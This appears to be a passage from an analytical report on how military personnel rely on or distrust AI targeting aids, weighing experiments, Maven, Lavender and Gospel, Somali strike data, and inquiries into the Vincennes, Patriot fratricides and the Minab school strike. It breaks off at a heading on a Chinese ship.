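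In the study's statistical model, trainees watching clear video made the right decision 94 per cent of the time when the stranger wore military clothing and held a rifle, but only 32 per cent of the time when he held the camera, which had an unusual shape. They therefore shot about two out of three people holding the camera. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues conclude from another breakdown of the results that trainees hesitated to pull the trigger, but these figures suggest the opposite. A correct label would have been most valuable in the camera clips. The model estimated one average effect of labels for each set of clips, so it might have missed a benefit that was limited to the camera clips.

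In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues suggest that the labels had so little effect partly because trainees had been warned that labels could be wrong, so some may have ignored them entirely. They also suspect that people tend to trust their own eyes over an unfamiliar tool. Many trainees reported that they stopped trusting the AI once they noticed its first mistake, which matches what Dietvorst and colleagues found with forecasts.

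It was reasonable for trainees to ignore these labels because, by design, about half of those that appeared were wrong. Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend that future experiments use an aid that is right 80 per cent of the time.

The second round, with 27 trainees, was also too small to support a firm conclusion that labels have no effect. For the blurred rifle clips, the model's estimated rate of correct decisions was 87 per cent with a wrong label and 70 per cent with no label. A gap of 17 points would be very important in combat, but it was not statistically significant in this sample, so a real effect of that size could have gone undetected.

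The trainees' own accounts suggest that labels matter more when people cannot see well. With clear video, about half said that a correct label had not affected them. Fewer said this with blurred video, where 38 per cent said that correct labels had helped and 45 per cent said that wrong labels had affected them negatively. The trainees remained confident in their decisions even when they were wrong. Several complained that the clips were slow and the enemy obvious, so they had plenty of time to look for themselves. An operator with four feeds and a few seconds for each would have less opportunity to do so.

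### A replica of a targeting system

The largest experiments with military participants are two with 2,015 Israeli personnel, reported in *Black Box Warfare* (*Journal of Conflict Resolution*, 2026). According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface and functions of a real decision support system for targeting and tested how it affected combat decisions.

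Participants assessed intelligence from either an AI or human analysts about a target, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*. Yahli Shereshevsky, a legal scholar and one of the investigators, writes in the Carnegie Endowment article *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. He and his colleagues found no evidence of automation bias.

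The finding counts against the common assumption that officers will defer to a machine's targets. Shereshevsky complains that legal and ethical writers often repeat this assumption without evidence. His participants belonged to a military that uses such systems, which makes them more relevant than students or civilians. He also calls the work a single study with clear limitations.

Neither the abstract nor Shereshevsky's article gives the size of the difference. With so many participants, a fairly small difference could be statistically significant. If each experiment had compared two groups of about 500, for instance, a gap of six or seven percentage points in their approval rates would have been enough. A gap of that size would prevent few strikes, though it would still interest psychologists.

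According to the abstract, "explainable AI" features reduced algorithm aversion and led to more thoughtful evaluation. Shereshevsky writes that more detailed information about the recommendation eliminated the gap between the groups. An officer who sees only a name and a score has to decide whether to trust the machine as a whole. Showing that the recommendation depends on, for example, an intercepted call and two drone sightings gives the officer specific evidence to assess.

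But closing the gap by making officers more willing to approve the machine's targets would be an improvement only if the targets were right. Romeo and Conti found in their review that explanations can make people accept a system without improving their decisions. To distinguish greater acceptance from better decisions, an experimenter has to include wrong recommendations and check whether the explanation helps officers catch them.

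People can also perform better with an aid they are reluctant to use. In a study by National Intelligence University (2023), experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately with AI agents that explained their recommendations better, yet they engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. People who considered themselves non-experts accepted recommendations more readily when the agent presented them differently each time, which is unrelated to the recommendations' quality.

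American research on military attitudes also describes wary users. In 2025 Paul Lushenko published a conjoint experiment with members of the US military. In such experiments, people choose between or rate imaginary options whose features vary at random, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. Kahn and colleagues cite it together with an earlier study of cadets' attitudes by Lushenko and Robert Sparrow, and conclude that some military respondents trust AI in theory but have a "conservative understanding of the appropriate use and oversight of AI". This evidence concerns what officers want from such systems, and an officer who believes in strict oversight may still approve a bad target at the end of a long shift.

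### Willingness to approve and ability to judge

The Israeli experiments measured how willing people were to approve a strike, while the aircraft task measured whether they could resist advice that was wrong. These are different abilities, and a person can change in one without changing in the other. Suppose that software recommends 100 targets, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong, and three officers review them:

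| Officer | Right targets approved | Wrong targets approved | Total approved | Wrong share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adams approves nine in ten of everything | 72 | 18 | 90 | 20% |
| Baker approves six in ten of everything | 48 | 12 | 60 | 20% |
| Clark checks each against other evidence | 76 | 4 | 80 | 5% |

Baker is no better than Adams at telling right targets from wrong ones, but approves far fewer, so a study of approval rates would record the difference as aversion. Baker's caution prevents six wrong strikes but also 24 right ones, and the targets Baker approves are wrong as often as those Adams approves. Clark is by far the best judge of the three, but Clark's approval rate does not show this because it lies between the other two.

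For the same reason, lower approval of the machine's targets does not rule out automation bias. Suppose officers approve 80 per cent of the targets that human analysts propose and 70 per cent of those that software proposes. They trust the software less, but if only half of its targets are right and they cannot tell which, they still trust it far too much. A researcher needs to know how accurate each source is to establish either bias.

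A strike decision also combines two questions, whereas the only question about the aircraft in the picture is whether it is an enemy, and the picture contains the answer. An officer who refuses a strike may doubt that the man in the building is a commander, or may believe it and still think that killing him is not worth the deaths of his neighbours. Only the doubt is a judgement about the machine. The finding that reluctance grew with expected collateral damage is consistent with either an aversion to machines or a sensible demand for better evidence when more lives are at risk. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking officers how likely the intelligence is to be correct, and then whether they would strike if it were.

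The experiments with known right answers have a different weakness. In both the West Point and the Australian studies, the advice was wrong about half the time, and no armed force would knowingly buy a system that inaccurate. The Australian trainees noticed mistakes within minutes and became suspicious, which operators of a good system rarely have reason to do. Since Lyell and Coiera found that consistently accurate aids produce more automation bias, the low error rates in these studies may be partly due to the poor advice.

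All these experiments also treat one decision at a time, whereas the software changes how many decisions officers make. Shereshevsky illustrates this with a human process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. If officers approved 90 per cent of the targets found by the human process, they would authorise 90 strikes a year. Even if aversion to the machine led them to approve only 30 per cent of its targets, they would authorise about 5,500.

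## What is known from systems in use

Armed forces and their suppliers publish figures on how many targets a staff handles with the software, how quickly and with how few people, but almost nothing on how often the decisions were right. Most evidence about reliance on the software in real operations therefore comes from witnesses, journalists and casualty counts.

### Exercises by two US corps

The best-known figure comes from Probasco, who reports that about 20 people in the 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven, matched a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. She does not specify whether they matched it on speed, number of targets or accuracy. Her team interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors, and attended one development exercise in June 2023.

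In 2003, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Iraqi File*, a team hunted for Scud missiles and other mobile targets, while Iraqi forces hid Scuds in trailers parked between houses on residential streets. Air Force Magazine (2003) counted 156 attacks on such "time-sensitive" targets and 686 on other "dynamic" ones. XVIII Airborne Corps, by contrast, practised on military bases in North Carolina and Nevada, using training equipment that had been placed there for the software to find, with no families living next to it. Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment* describes the software detecting this equipment, after which an artillery brigade fired live rounds and a B-52 dropped live bombs. The staff also showed that it could complete approval for sensitive targets within two hours.

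The headcounts may not be comparable either. Probasco writes that the 2003 cell "benefitted from" its 2,000 staff, which could include people who collected and processed intelligence for it. The figure of 20 leaves out the engineers who built and maintained Maven, which involved at least 21 companies. The software surely saved labour by replacing many manual steps, but nobody has shown that it made each person a hundred times as productive.

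Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reports later, stronger versions of the claim from Vice Admiral Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. He said that the 20 people had exceeded the older cell's performance and that Maven could already make the thousand decisions an hour that Army leaders had hoped for. The corps held a "1,000 decisions an hour" exercise in June 2023, but the Field Artillery Association says the exercise's purpose was to ensure that the corps' data were ready.

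CSIS, citing Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, reports that an anonymous official at Whitworth's agency said computer vision made targeting ten times faster and language models added a fivefold increase. If these gains multiply, a job that once took an hour would now take 72 seconds. The claim does not include error rates for the slower or faster process.

V Corps, an Army headquarters that works with NATO allies in eastern Europe, used Maven in a simulated defence called Warfighter 26-03. *The Brain of the Battlefield* (Blanco, 2026), the Army's own account, reports that a sergeant major credits such software with faster and better decisions, but it gives no times or error rates. Major Jeffrey Wilson, an analyst on the staff, was more cautious, saying that tools a unit has not adapted to its own way of working risk producing outputs that are "inconsistent or not actionable". A simulation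 would be a good place to measure how often this happens, because the organisers know where every enemy unit is.

From 2022, the 18th Airborne Corps also used Maven in a real war, passing the locations of possible targets ("points of interest") to Ukrainian forces. *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book, reports that the corps shared 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm in rapid succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." That may be automation bias, but some targets, such as a tank in an open field, take only a moment to confirm, and the quotation doesn't indicate whether these were as easy to identify.

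Probasco heard that some soldiers in the same corps did the opposite, switching off algorithms when they noticed a fall in accuracy, which is close to calibrated reliance. But this depended on their noticing, and soldiers can find out what the software missed much more easily on a training range than when looking at images of territory behind enemy lines.

### The pace of the war with Iran

The US campaign against Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what was possible before the system existed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day.

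The comparison with earlier wars depends heavily on what is counted. Air Force Magazine put the number of strikes in the 2003 Iraq war at about 20,000. Even spread over the six weeks to the declared end of major combat, that is more than 450 a day without Maven. There may have been fewer targets than strikes, since a force can hit one target several times, and 78 per cent of the air effort in 2003 supported ground troops. Still, anyone claiming that Maven increased capacity tenfold needs to specify whether capacity means bombs dropped, targets hit or targets that a given number of staff can process.

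A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but that rate doesn't show how long an officer had to review each one. Many teams can work at the same time, and planners may have prepared many of the targets long before, as they did in 2003. Newman's *The Iraqi File* quotes the air commander, Lieutenant General Michael Moseley, as saying that there had been "more preparation, pre-hostilities, than perhaps some people realize". The published totals for 2026 do not separate prepared targets from new ones.

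A headline figure of 1,000 targets in a day does not show how much time planners had for each one, because some may have been prepared earlier. Suppose that planners had prepared 900 of the targets over the previous 90 days, at ten a day, and that ten teams shared the remaining 100. Each team would then have had 2.4 hours per new target. If all 1,000 were new that morning, the same ten teams would have had 14.4 minutes for each.

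Even a target that analysts studied for hours may have changed if they did the work years ago. Central Command's preliminary assessment of the strike on a school in Minab points to this kind of error. The time spent on the original analysis does not show whether anyone checked the target again before the attack.

Review may even have been shorter after the first day, although the number of targets fell to about 320 a day. By then the force had probably used up much of any prepared list, and Klare writes that Maven can take in damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A larger share of the later targets may therefore have been new.

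Little is public about how humans review the targets. Klare writes that human officers "supposedly" check every target before a strike order. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, has said that AI tools sift data in seconds so that leaders can decide faster. His statement does not show how long leaders spend on each target or how often they reject one. Palantir's UK head said that military customers decide who makes which decision, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site. The same article quotes Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London, who thinks the emphasis on speed and scale leaves "very little time for meaningful verification". She may be right, but the pace alone does not show that officers have too little time to verify targets.

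Rozouvan reports in *Special Report*, an article for the defence publisher Janes based on conversations with Palantir staff, that parts of the software can be automated so that a person approves the target and the system makes the remaining connections between sensor and weapon. In the older process, an officer matching a weapon to a target might have noticed something odd about the target. If software does that work, the person who approves the target may be the last one to look at it, which could make each review matter more.

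### Gospel and Lavender

Unlike the American figures, testimony about Israel's systems describes an officer approving targets. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call, published the accounts of six Israeli intelligence officers. They described a system called Lavender, which at one point listed as many as 37,000 Palestinian men as linked to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. One officer, whom Airwars also quotes, reported spending about 20 seconds on each target, handling dozens a day and having "zero added-value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

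According to the same accounts, the army approved Lavender for wide use after a sample check found it was right about 90 per cent of the time. If the sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 men had no such link. This is not a count of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and some strikes killed other people in the same building.

The army disputed this account, calling some of the claims baseless. It said it used no AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts who is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its directives require analysts to verify independently that each target is lawful. According to a 2026 account of Israeli procedure, legal advisers, engineers and senior intelligence officers revise suggested targets in a "target room", and AI has not changed the principle that only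 a commander can decide to use force.

These accounts conflict less than they appear to. The army and the later account describe what the rules require, whereas the officers describe what they did in the months after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. Some officers may have skipped a demanding procedure, or the army may have had different procedures for different targets. Gospel recommends buildings, which a room full of specialists may review, while the officers were talking about large numbers of low-ranking men. Officers could also have used Lavender as a list of confirmed operatives even if, as the army says, it is not one. Neither the testimony of six anonymous witnesses nor a written directive can establish how common the 20-second approval was.

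Even if the testimony is entirely accurate, much of it describes decisions by commanders, and only some of it could describe automation bias. An officer who knows that one name in ten is wrong, and approves the names because superiors have accepted that rate, does not overestimate the machine's accuracy. One source said that for a junior militant "you're willing to take the margin of error", which is a judgement about how many mistaken killings are acceptable. Several sources said that in earlier wars a legal adviser signed off on individual targets, and that after 7 October the process sped up under pressure for more targets.

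The 20-second reviews may also reflect policy. At 20 seconds each, three dozen targets take 12 minutes. Unless other duties filled the rest of the day, the officer had time to look longer, so the reviews were probably brief because the officer or the unit thought a junior suspect deserved no more. To show automation bias, an investigator would need to find contrary evidence that the officer missed or ignored, such as a report in the file that the man was a schoolteacher with the same name as a fighter. The public testimony does not include such a file.

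Commanders can also increase the number of errors by lowering the cut-off for selecting targets, even if officers review names in the same way. Suppose a program scores people by how closely their behaviour resembles that of known fighters. With a high cut-off, it selects 5,000 people, 250 of them (5 per cent) civilians. Commanders then lower the cut-off to get more targets, which adds 15,000 people, 3,000 of them (20 per cent) civilians. If reviewers catch one civilian in ten throughout, the number they miss rises from 225 to 2,925, and someone who saw only the results might conclude that they had become careless.

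The effect of Gospel on the number of targets is also hard to measure. Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division using Gospel generated 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before, and that the military attacked half of them. By another estimate, only about 200 of the 1,500 targets struck in that war came from Gospel. At 100 a day, the 11-day war would have produced 1,100 targets, so Kohavi's figure probably describes the output of the whole division, including its hundreds of soldiers, rather than that of Gospel alone.

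Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that this growth in targets is dangerous even when each target is lawful. The law of war permits attacks on lawful targets but does not require them, and armies have held back partly because they could not find more targets. Israel's air force ran out of targets in 2014 and 2021. Software removes that limit and may lead to far more destruction, even if operators do not trust it too much. Shereshevsky leaves open whether a state in a bitter urban war would be much more restrained without the software.

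### Early use of Maven in Somalia

The most direct attempt to connect one of these systems with civilian harm appeared on 18 November 2026. Shabibi (2026), in *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars, compared US strikes in Somalia before and after December 2017, when the Pentagon brought Maven's computer vision to a base there. The Intercept published it jointly, and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026) summarises the figures:

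| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Strikes attributed to US forces | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

The third row is the second divided by the first. The increase in strikes accounts for 35 of the 54 additional deaths, since 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians at the earlier average per strike. The other 19 deaths reflect a higher average per strike, which a few very deadly attacks could explain. The change from one strike in seven to one in five is also uncertain. With so few strikes, chance alone would produce a gap of that size, in either direction, roughly a quarter of the time.

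The counts come largely from local reports. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the information for the years before 2019. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates that declared or likely US actions have killed 91 to 167 civilians since 2007, and warns that it has become harder to tell who carried out a given attack. The new analysis counts at least 104 civilian deaths in four years, probably because it also includes strikes with weaker evidence of American responsibility. The Intercept (2020) reported that US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed in April 2018, although its internal documents recorded allegations of at least 18 killed or wounded in the first half of 2019.

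Other changes could have caused the increase. Before Maven arrived, President Trump had designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". In March 2017, his administration loosened the rules for strikes there, which had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. It also let lower-ranking commanders approve strikes, and the military used private contractors more. Any of these changes could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike. About nine of the 24 months in the "before" period fell under the new rules. A month-by-month count would help show whether the rise began with the rules or with the software.

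December 2017 is also a doubtful starting date for the software. Kraus, citing Manson's book, reports that the special operators in Somalia at first found Maven useless and disconnected it, but later found it helpful at times. During one live raid it detected a person hiding in bushes whom the human screeners had missed, but more than half of its detections were wrong. Nobody outside the military knows how many of the 153 strikes involved Maven. If the operators had it switched off for much of the period, it could not have caused much of the harm. Their initial rejection of Maven was the opposite of automation bias, and it was sensible given how unreliable the software was.

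Shabibi found no evidence that the software reduced harm, so the analysis counts against claims that it made strikes safer. But the analysis cannot rule out that it did, because harm might have risen even more without it. The headline of The Intercept's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) is accurate about the order of events. The article, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, calls it "nigh impossible" to establish AI's role across enough cases. Palantir replied that Maven's technology is critical to deterrence and to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but did not address the Somali figures. The article includes no reply from the Pentagon.

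Shabibi also describes a strike in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. It killed two men and maimed a third, Barakat, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim. If he was telling the truth, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was judging the people in it to be a threat. A study of automation bias would need to establish whether the commander made that judgement because a machine had flagged the vehicle, or would have done the same after a soldier's warning.

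### What is missing from the records

The military itself may be unable to say whether AI contributed to a particular strike. In February 2024 the United States struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, and Central Command's chief technology officer said that Maven had helped to identify targets. One strike in Iraq killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. When Airwars and The Independent asked about his death, a spokesperson first said there was no indication that the military had used AI in the targeting, then said the military had "no way of knowing" whether this was one of the strikes the officer had described. Airwars has read hundreds of US assessments of civilian harm and found that they did not examine the technology used to choose targets.

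Secrecy about rejected targets matters because it is hard to judge reviewers from a list of bad strikes alone. For example, two staffs might each approve 1,000 targets, 50 of them wrong, so that the public sees 50 bad strikes from each. If the first staff's software proposed 55 wrong targets, its reviewers stopped five, or 9 per cent. If the second staff's software proposed 500 wrong targets, its reviewers stopped 450, or 90 per cent.

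Armed forces do not always keep records of what analysts reject. The Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a think tank in Washington, found in its review of the 2021 Gaza war that Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts judged not to show a target. Without those records, the software cannot learn from the cases in which people overruled it, and researchers cannot count those cases. Kohavi's statement that the force attacked half of its new targets in 2021 does not show how often people overruled the software, because a commander may leave a target alone for lack of aircraft as well as for lack of evidence.

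Omission errors leave even less evidence. According to documents that Haaretz obtained in 2026, software aboard Israeli Hermes drones selects which sightings to relay to commanders and troops. If it fails to relay a launcher, or a family walking into a target area, they may never learn of it.

The available evidence also probably overrepresents cases of excessive trust. A wrong approval can leave a crater, bereaved relatives and sometimes a troubled officer who speaks to a journalist. Refusing a wrong target leaves nothing to report, and if an officer refuses a correct one, the harm may come weeks later from a rocket that nobody traces back to the refusal. This imbalance could explain part of the contrast between reports from wars and the Israeli experiments, which found no automation bias.

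Wartime use of the software has no planned comparison group of similar staffs working without it, but the spread of Maven came close to providing one. Kraus reports that Maven reached more than 60 sites in 2018 and that many potential users were reluctant. The Pentagon could compare early and late adopters over the same months and under the same rules, although the early sites may have differed in other ways. It would need to know which strikes had used the software.

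## Investigations of errors and near misses

An inquiry into a single mistake can sometimes establish details that strike totals omit, such as what was on the screen, what else the crew knew and how long they had to think. Official inquiries did this for the USS Vincennes, which shot down an airliner in 1988, and for the Patriot missile batteries that shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. The public has learned about two cases from the 2026 war with Iran, a strike on a school and a planned raid on a Chinese ship, mainly from journalists and unnamed officials.

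Automation bias is established if someone demonstrably relied on the software when other available evidence should have stopped them. It is plausible if the known facts fit that explanation but also others. It is unsupported if nothing in the record suggests it.

### The USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser Vincennes was exchanging fire with Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iranian military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board.

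The ship carried Aegis, a combat system combining radar tracking, identification and weapons control. Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the US military's inquiry, could compare the data Aegis recorded with the crew's recollections. The recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily within a commercial air corridor. Its transponder, a device that answers radio interrogation with a code, was sending a type used by civilian aircraft.

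But an operator in the ship's combat centre reported a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. Fogarty thought that the operator had probably left his equipment pointed at the airport, where it could have picked up a military aircraft on the ground. Others then treated the track as an F-14, and some reported that it was descending when it was climbing. The flight had left 27 minutes late, which made it harder to match with the timetable, and its pilots did not answer the ship's radio warnings. The captain, who was still fighting the gunboats, relied on what his crew told him and gave the order to fire.

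Fogarty concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part in the incident. The crew expected an attack and interpreted the figures to fit that expectation. Fogarty also recommended changing the equipment, because the large screens in front of the captain did not show altitude. An operator had to read it from a small panel and compare successive readings to tell whether an aircraft was climbing.

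The inquiry's findings do not establish algorithm aversion, which is how Kahn and colleagues treat the case. Aegis displayed a height, a speed and a code, and people decided what kind of aircraft these belonged to. An operator who misreads a height, or calls out one he expects to see, has not rejected a machine's advice. To show algorithm aversion, Fogarty would have had to find someone who saw the correct figures and distrusted them because they came from a computer.

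Automation bias is also unsupported as an explanation, with one qualification. If the operator did see the misleading military code, that too came from a machine, so the crew may have trusted one instrument too much while misreading another. They could not have used a rule of "believe the equipment" to decide which reading to believe. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, judged that the same aircraft was no threat. His ship was not in a gun battle, but his judgment shows that a better decision was possible with the information available that morning.

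### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is a ground-based air defence system. Its software classifies what the radar detects and can either fire automatically or recommend that the crew fire. On the night of 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery near the Kuwaiti border shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April, Patriot missiles destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot. Between these two incidents, an American F-16 pilot fired on a Patriot radar that had locked on to his aircraft.

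In the Tornado case, the software wrongly classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and therefore as a threat to the battery itself. Britain's board of inquiry found that the software's criteria for recognising such missiles were so broad that a jet descending towards its airfield could meet them. The Tornado should have answered the battery's electronic challenge with a friendly code, but its equipment had probably failed without warning the crew.

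The battery's crew had little information that could have helped them catch the software's error. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they had no direct view of the wider air picture. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was coming at them. The board found that they had followed the rules for self-defence. It criticised their training, which covered generic threats but did not focus on the threats they would meet in Iraq or on how to spot a false alarm. It thought a fuller air picture would have made the crew more likely to recognise the Tornado as friendly.

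The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 on Patriot's performance in the war. It found that the system's operating procedures were largely automatic and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This makes sense under a heavy missile attack, when people can't keep up, but in Iraq Patriot batteries engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. The panel also blamed unreliable electronic identification and poor sharing of the air picture, and recommended giving operators more control.

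The sortie count is valuable because investigators of errors rarely have one. Two aircraft were lost in 41,000 sorties, or about one in every 20,000. With some 60 Patriot units in the field, many radars observed each flight, and the panel estimated that there were millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft. A crew could therefore train for years with a system this accurate and never see it misclassify one.

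The crew that shot down the Tornado made a commission error. Automation bias is a plausible cause but not an established one, because the crew had almost no evidence against the classification and very little time to look for any. A careful crew might have fired too. The evidence of automation bias in the Army as an organisation is stronger, because the Army had chosen automatic procedures and taught its soldiers to trust them. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the incidents afterwards, criticised this trust as unwarranted and uncritical, and thought that routine drills had not prepared crews to supervise the software.

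The loss of the F/A-18 fits automation bias less well. The system had mistaken the jet for a ballistic missile. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* that an officer ordered the launchers made ready without meaning to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode and the missiles launched. If his account is right, the people involved did not realise what their order would allow the machine to do, and nobody accepted a bad recommendation.

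In 2024 CSET compared Patriot with the Navy's Aegis, a similar system used at sea. It argued that each service's training and doctrine shaped how its people relied on the software, with the Army leaving more to the machine and the Navy keeping people in closer control. The comparison helps explain why training individuals better might not be enough, since a gunner cannot easily be sceptical of software when his service has built its procedures around trusting it. But the two services also differ in other ways, including the threats they face and the time they have to respond. Close human control also did not prevent the Vincennes, an Aegis ship, from shooting down an airliner.

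### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American campaign against Iran, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The strike killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter's account of a Bloomberg investigation. Some counts are as high as 175.

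American databases listed the site as a facility of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, which it had once been. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, which found that the school stood inside a Guard naval compound until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016. The school was still fewer than 100 yards from the base. By 2018, satellite images showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. Maven did not flag that the database entry was out of date.

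Bloomberg reported that at least one analyst on the American side spotted the changes in 2019 but logged them in a system that did not connect to the main intelligence database. The correction therefore existed for more than six years before the strike, but nothing public indicates that anyone who planned or approved the attack had seen it.

Only the outline of what those people did is known. To keep pace on the first day, staffs used Maven to build and vet target lists in minutes instead of hours. No civilian-harm official reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut its staff for preventing civilian harm by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and the team at Central Command had shrunk from ten people to one.

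#### Weighing the causes

Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that flawed intelligence, old satellite imagery, staff cuts and overreliance on AI had all contributed. The newsletter's headline, that the Pentagon "blames AI", overstates its own text, which lists AI as one of several causes. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, the Los Angeles Times described the investigators' findings differently, identifying two central failures: the analyst's note that was missed and the systems that did not communicate with each other. Both failures could have misled staff who were not using AI.

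The first cause was the wrong database entry. If it had read "school", the strike would probably not have happened, however fast the staff worked. The other causes, which explain why nobody caught the mistake, are harder to rank.

Fresh imagery would very likely have helped, because signs of a school had been visible from space for about eight years. The effect of the staff cuts is less certain. Ten people sharing the first day's roughly 1,000 targets would have had about 100 each, too many to study closely in a day. But they could have spread the work over weeks if planners had prepared the targets in advance, and they might have given priority to buildings next to military bases, whereas a single person could hardly have done either.

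"Overreliance on AI" is the vaguest item on the list. Some Central Command personnel reportedly expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence. If an officer who approved this target skipped a check because of that expectation, the strike involved an omission error and automation bias. But the phrase could also mean that commanders set a pace only software could sustain, which left officers no time for checks, regardless of what they believed about Maven. That would be a decision about how to fight a war, and the commanders who made it may have judged the software's accuracy correctly.

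O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that former officials lean towards the explanation based on pace. They think the systems largely performed as programmed, but the people behind them may have been unable to keep up. One of them, the former State Department official Steven Feldstein, said that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many potential high-value targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

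Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. If this is correct, the reported expectation is more worrying, because reviewers who rely on a warning system that does not exist will miss all the errors it was supposed to catch, rather than just some of them, as they would if they overestimated how often a real system works.

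Automation bias is therefore plausible in Minab but not established. To establish it, the Pentagon would have to release evidence on whether the officers who handled this target expected a warning, could open newer images, and had time to do so. A general finding that "some personnel" expected Maven to help does not show that these officers did.

#### What officials have acknowledged

Some Pentagon staff knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to Bloomberg's sources, but President Trump at first publicly suggested that Iran was. About two weeks later, NPR confirmed that a preliminary assessment had attributed the strike to an American Tomahawk missile. Admiral Cooper of Central Command later testified that the incident "correlated" with a US attack. As of 22 September, the military had not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to The Yeshiva World's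 *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike*, which also draws on Bloomberg.

The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises reporting by CNN, describes an independent investigation that began in March and interviewed service members involved in the strike. The results remain unpublished, though officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been nearly complete for months. A Pentagon spokesperson said only that the incident was still under investigation. More than 120 Democratic members of Congress have asked what part AI played in choosing targets, but the Pentagon has published no finding on this. Pentagon officials say that Maven does not select or remove targets independently and that commanders make the decision to strike.

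#### Changes to targeting checks

The military changed its procedures without waiting for the report. Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software, according to The Yeshiva World. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts decide whether a building is in military or civilian use. The military has also added more open-source intelligence, which gives analysts a better picture of civilian life around a target. It has tightened the rules for reviewing and updating planned targets before a strike.

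These changes address the type of error that occurred in Minab, but they work only if the software has access to something that contradicts the old database entry, such as a recent commercial image or the analyst's note from 2019. Open-source material might supply that evidence. Even then, Maven cannot correct the military's authoritative databases, so unless a person corrects the entry, the next staff to use it may get the same wrong information.

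The new warnings could also encourage the expectation that some personnel already had. Suppose that 20 targets on a list have become civilian sites, and that analysts checking by hand catch 12 and miss 8. If software takes over the checking and analysts look only at the targets it flags, the number missed falls to 5 when the software flags 15 of the 20, but rises to 12 when it flags only 8, even though all its warnings were useful. If analysts keep checking the unflagged targets as carefully as before, and catch the same share of errors, they miss only about 5, even with the weaker software. Whether the overhaul makes strikes safer therefore depends partly on how analysts treat unflagged targets. Some defence officials and outside experts still fear that outdated intelligence could lead to another deadly mistake.

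### The Chinese ship

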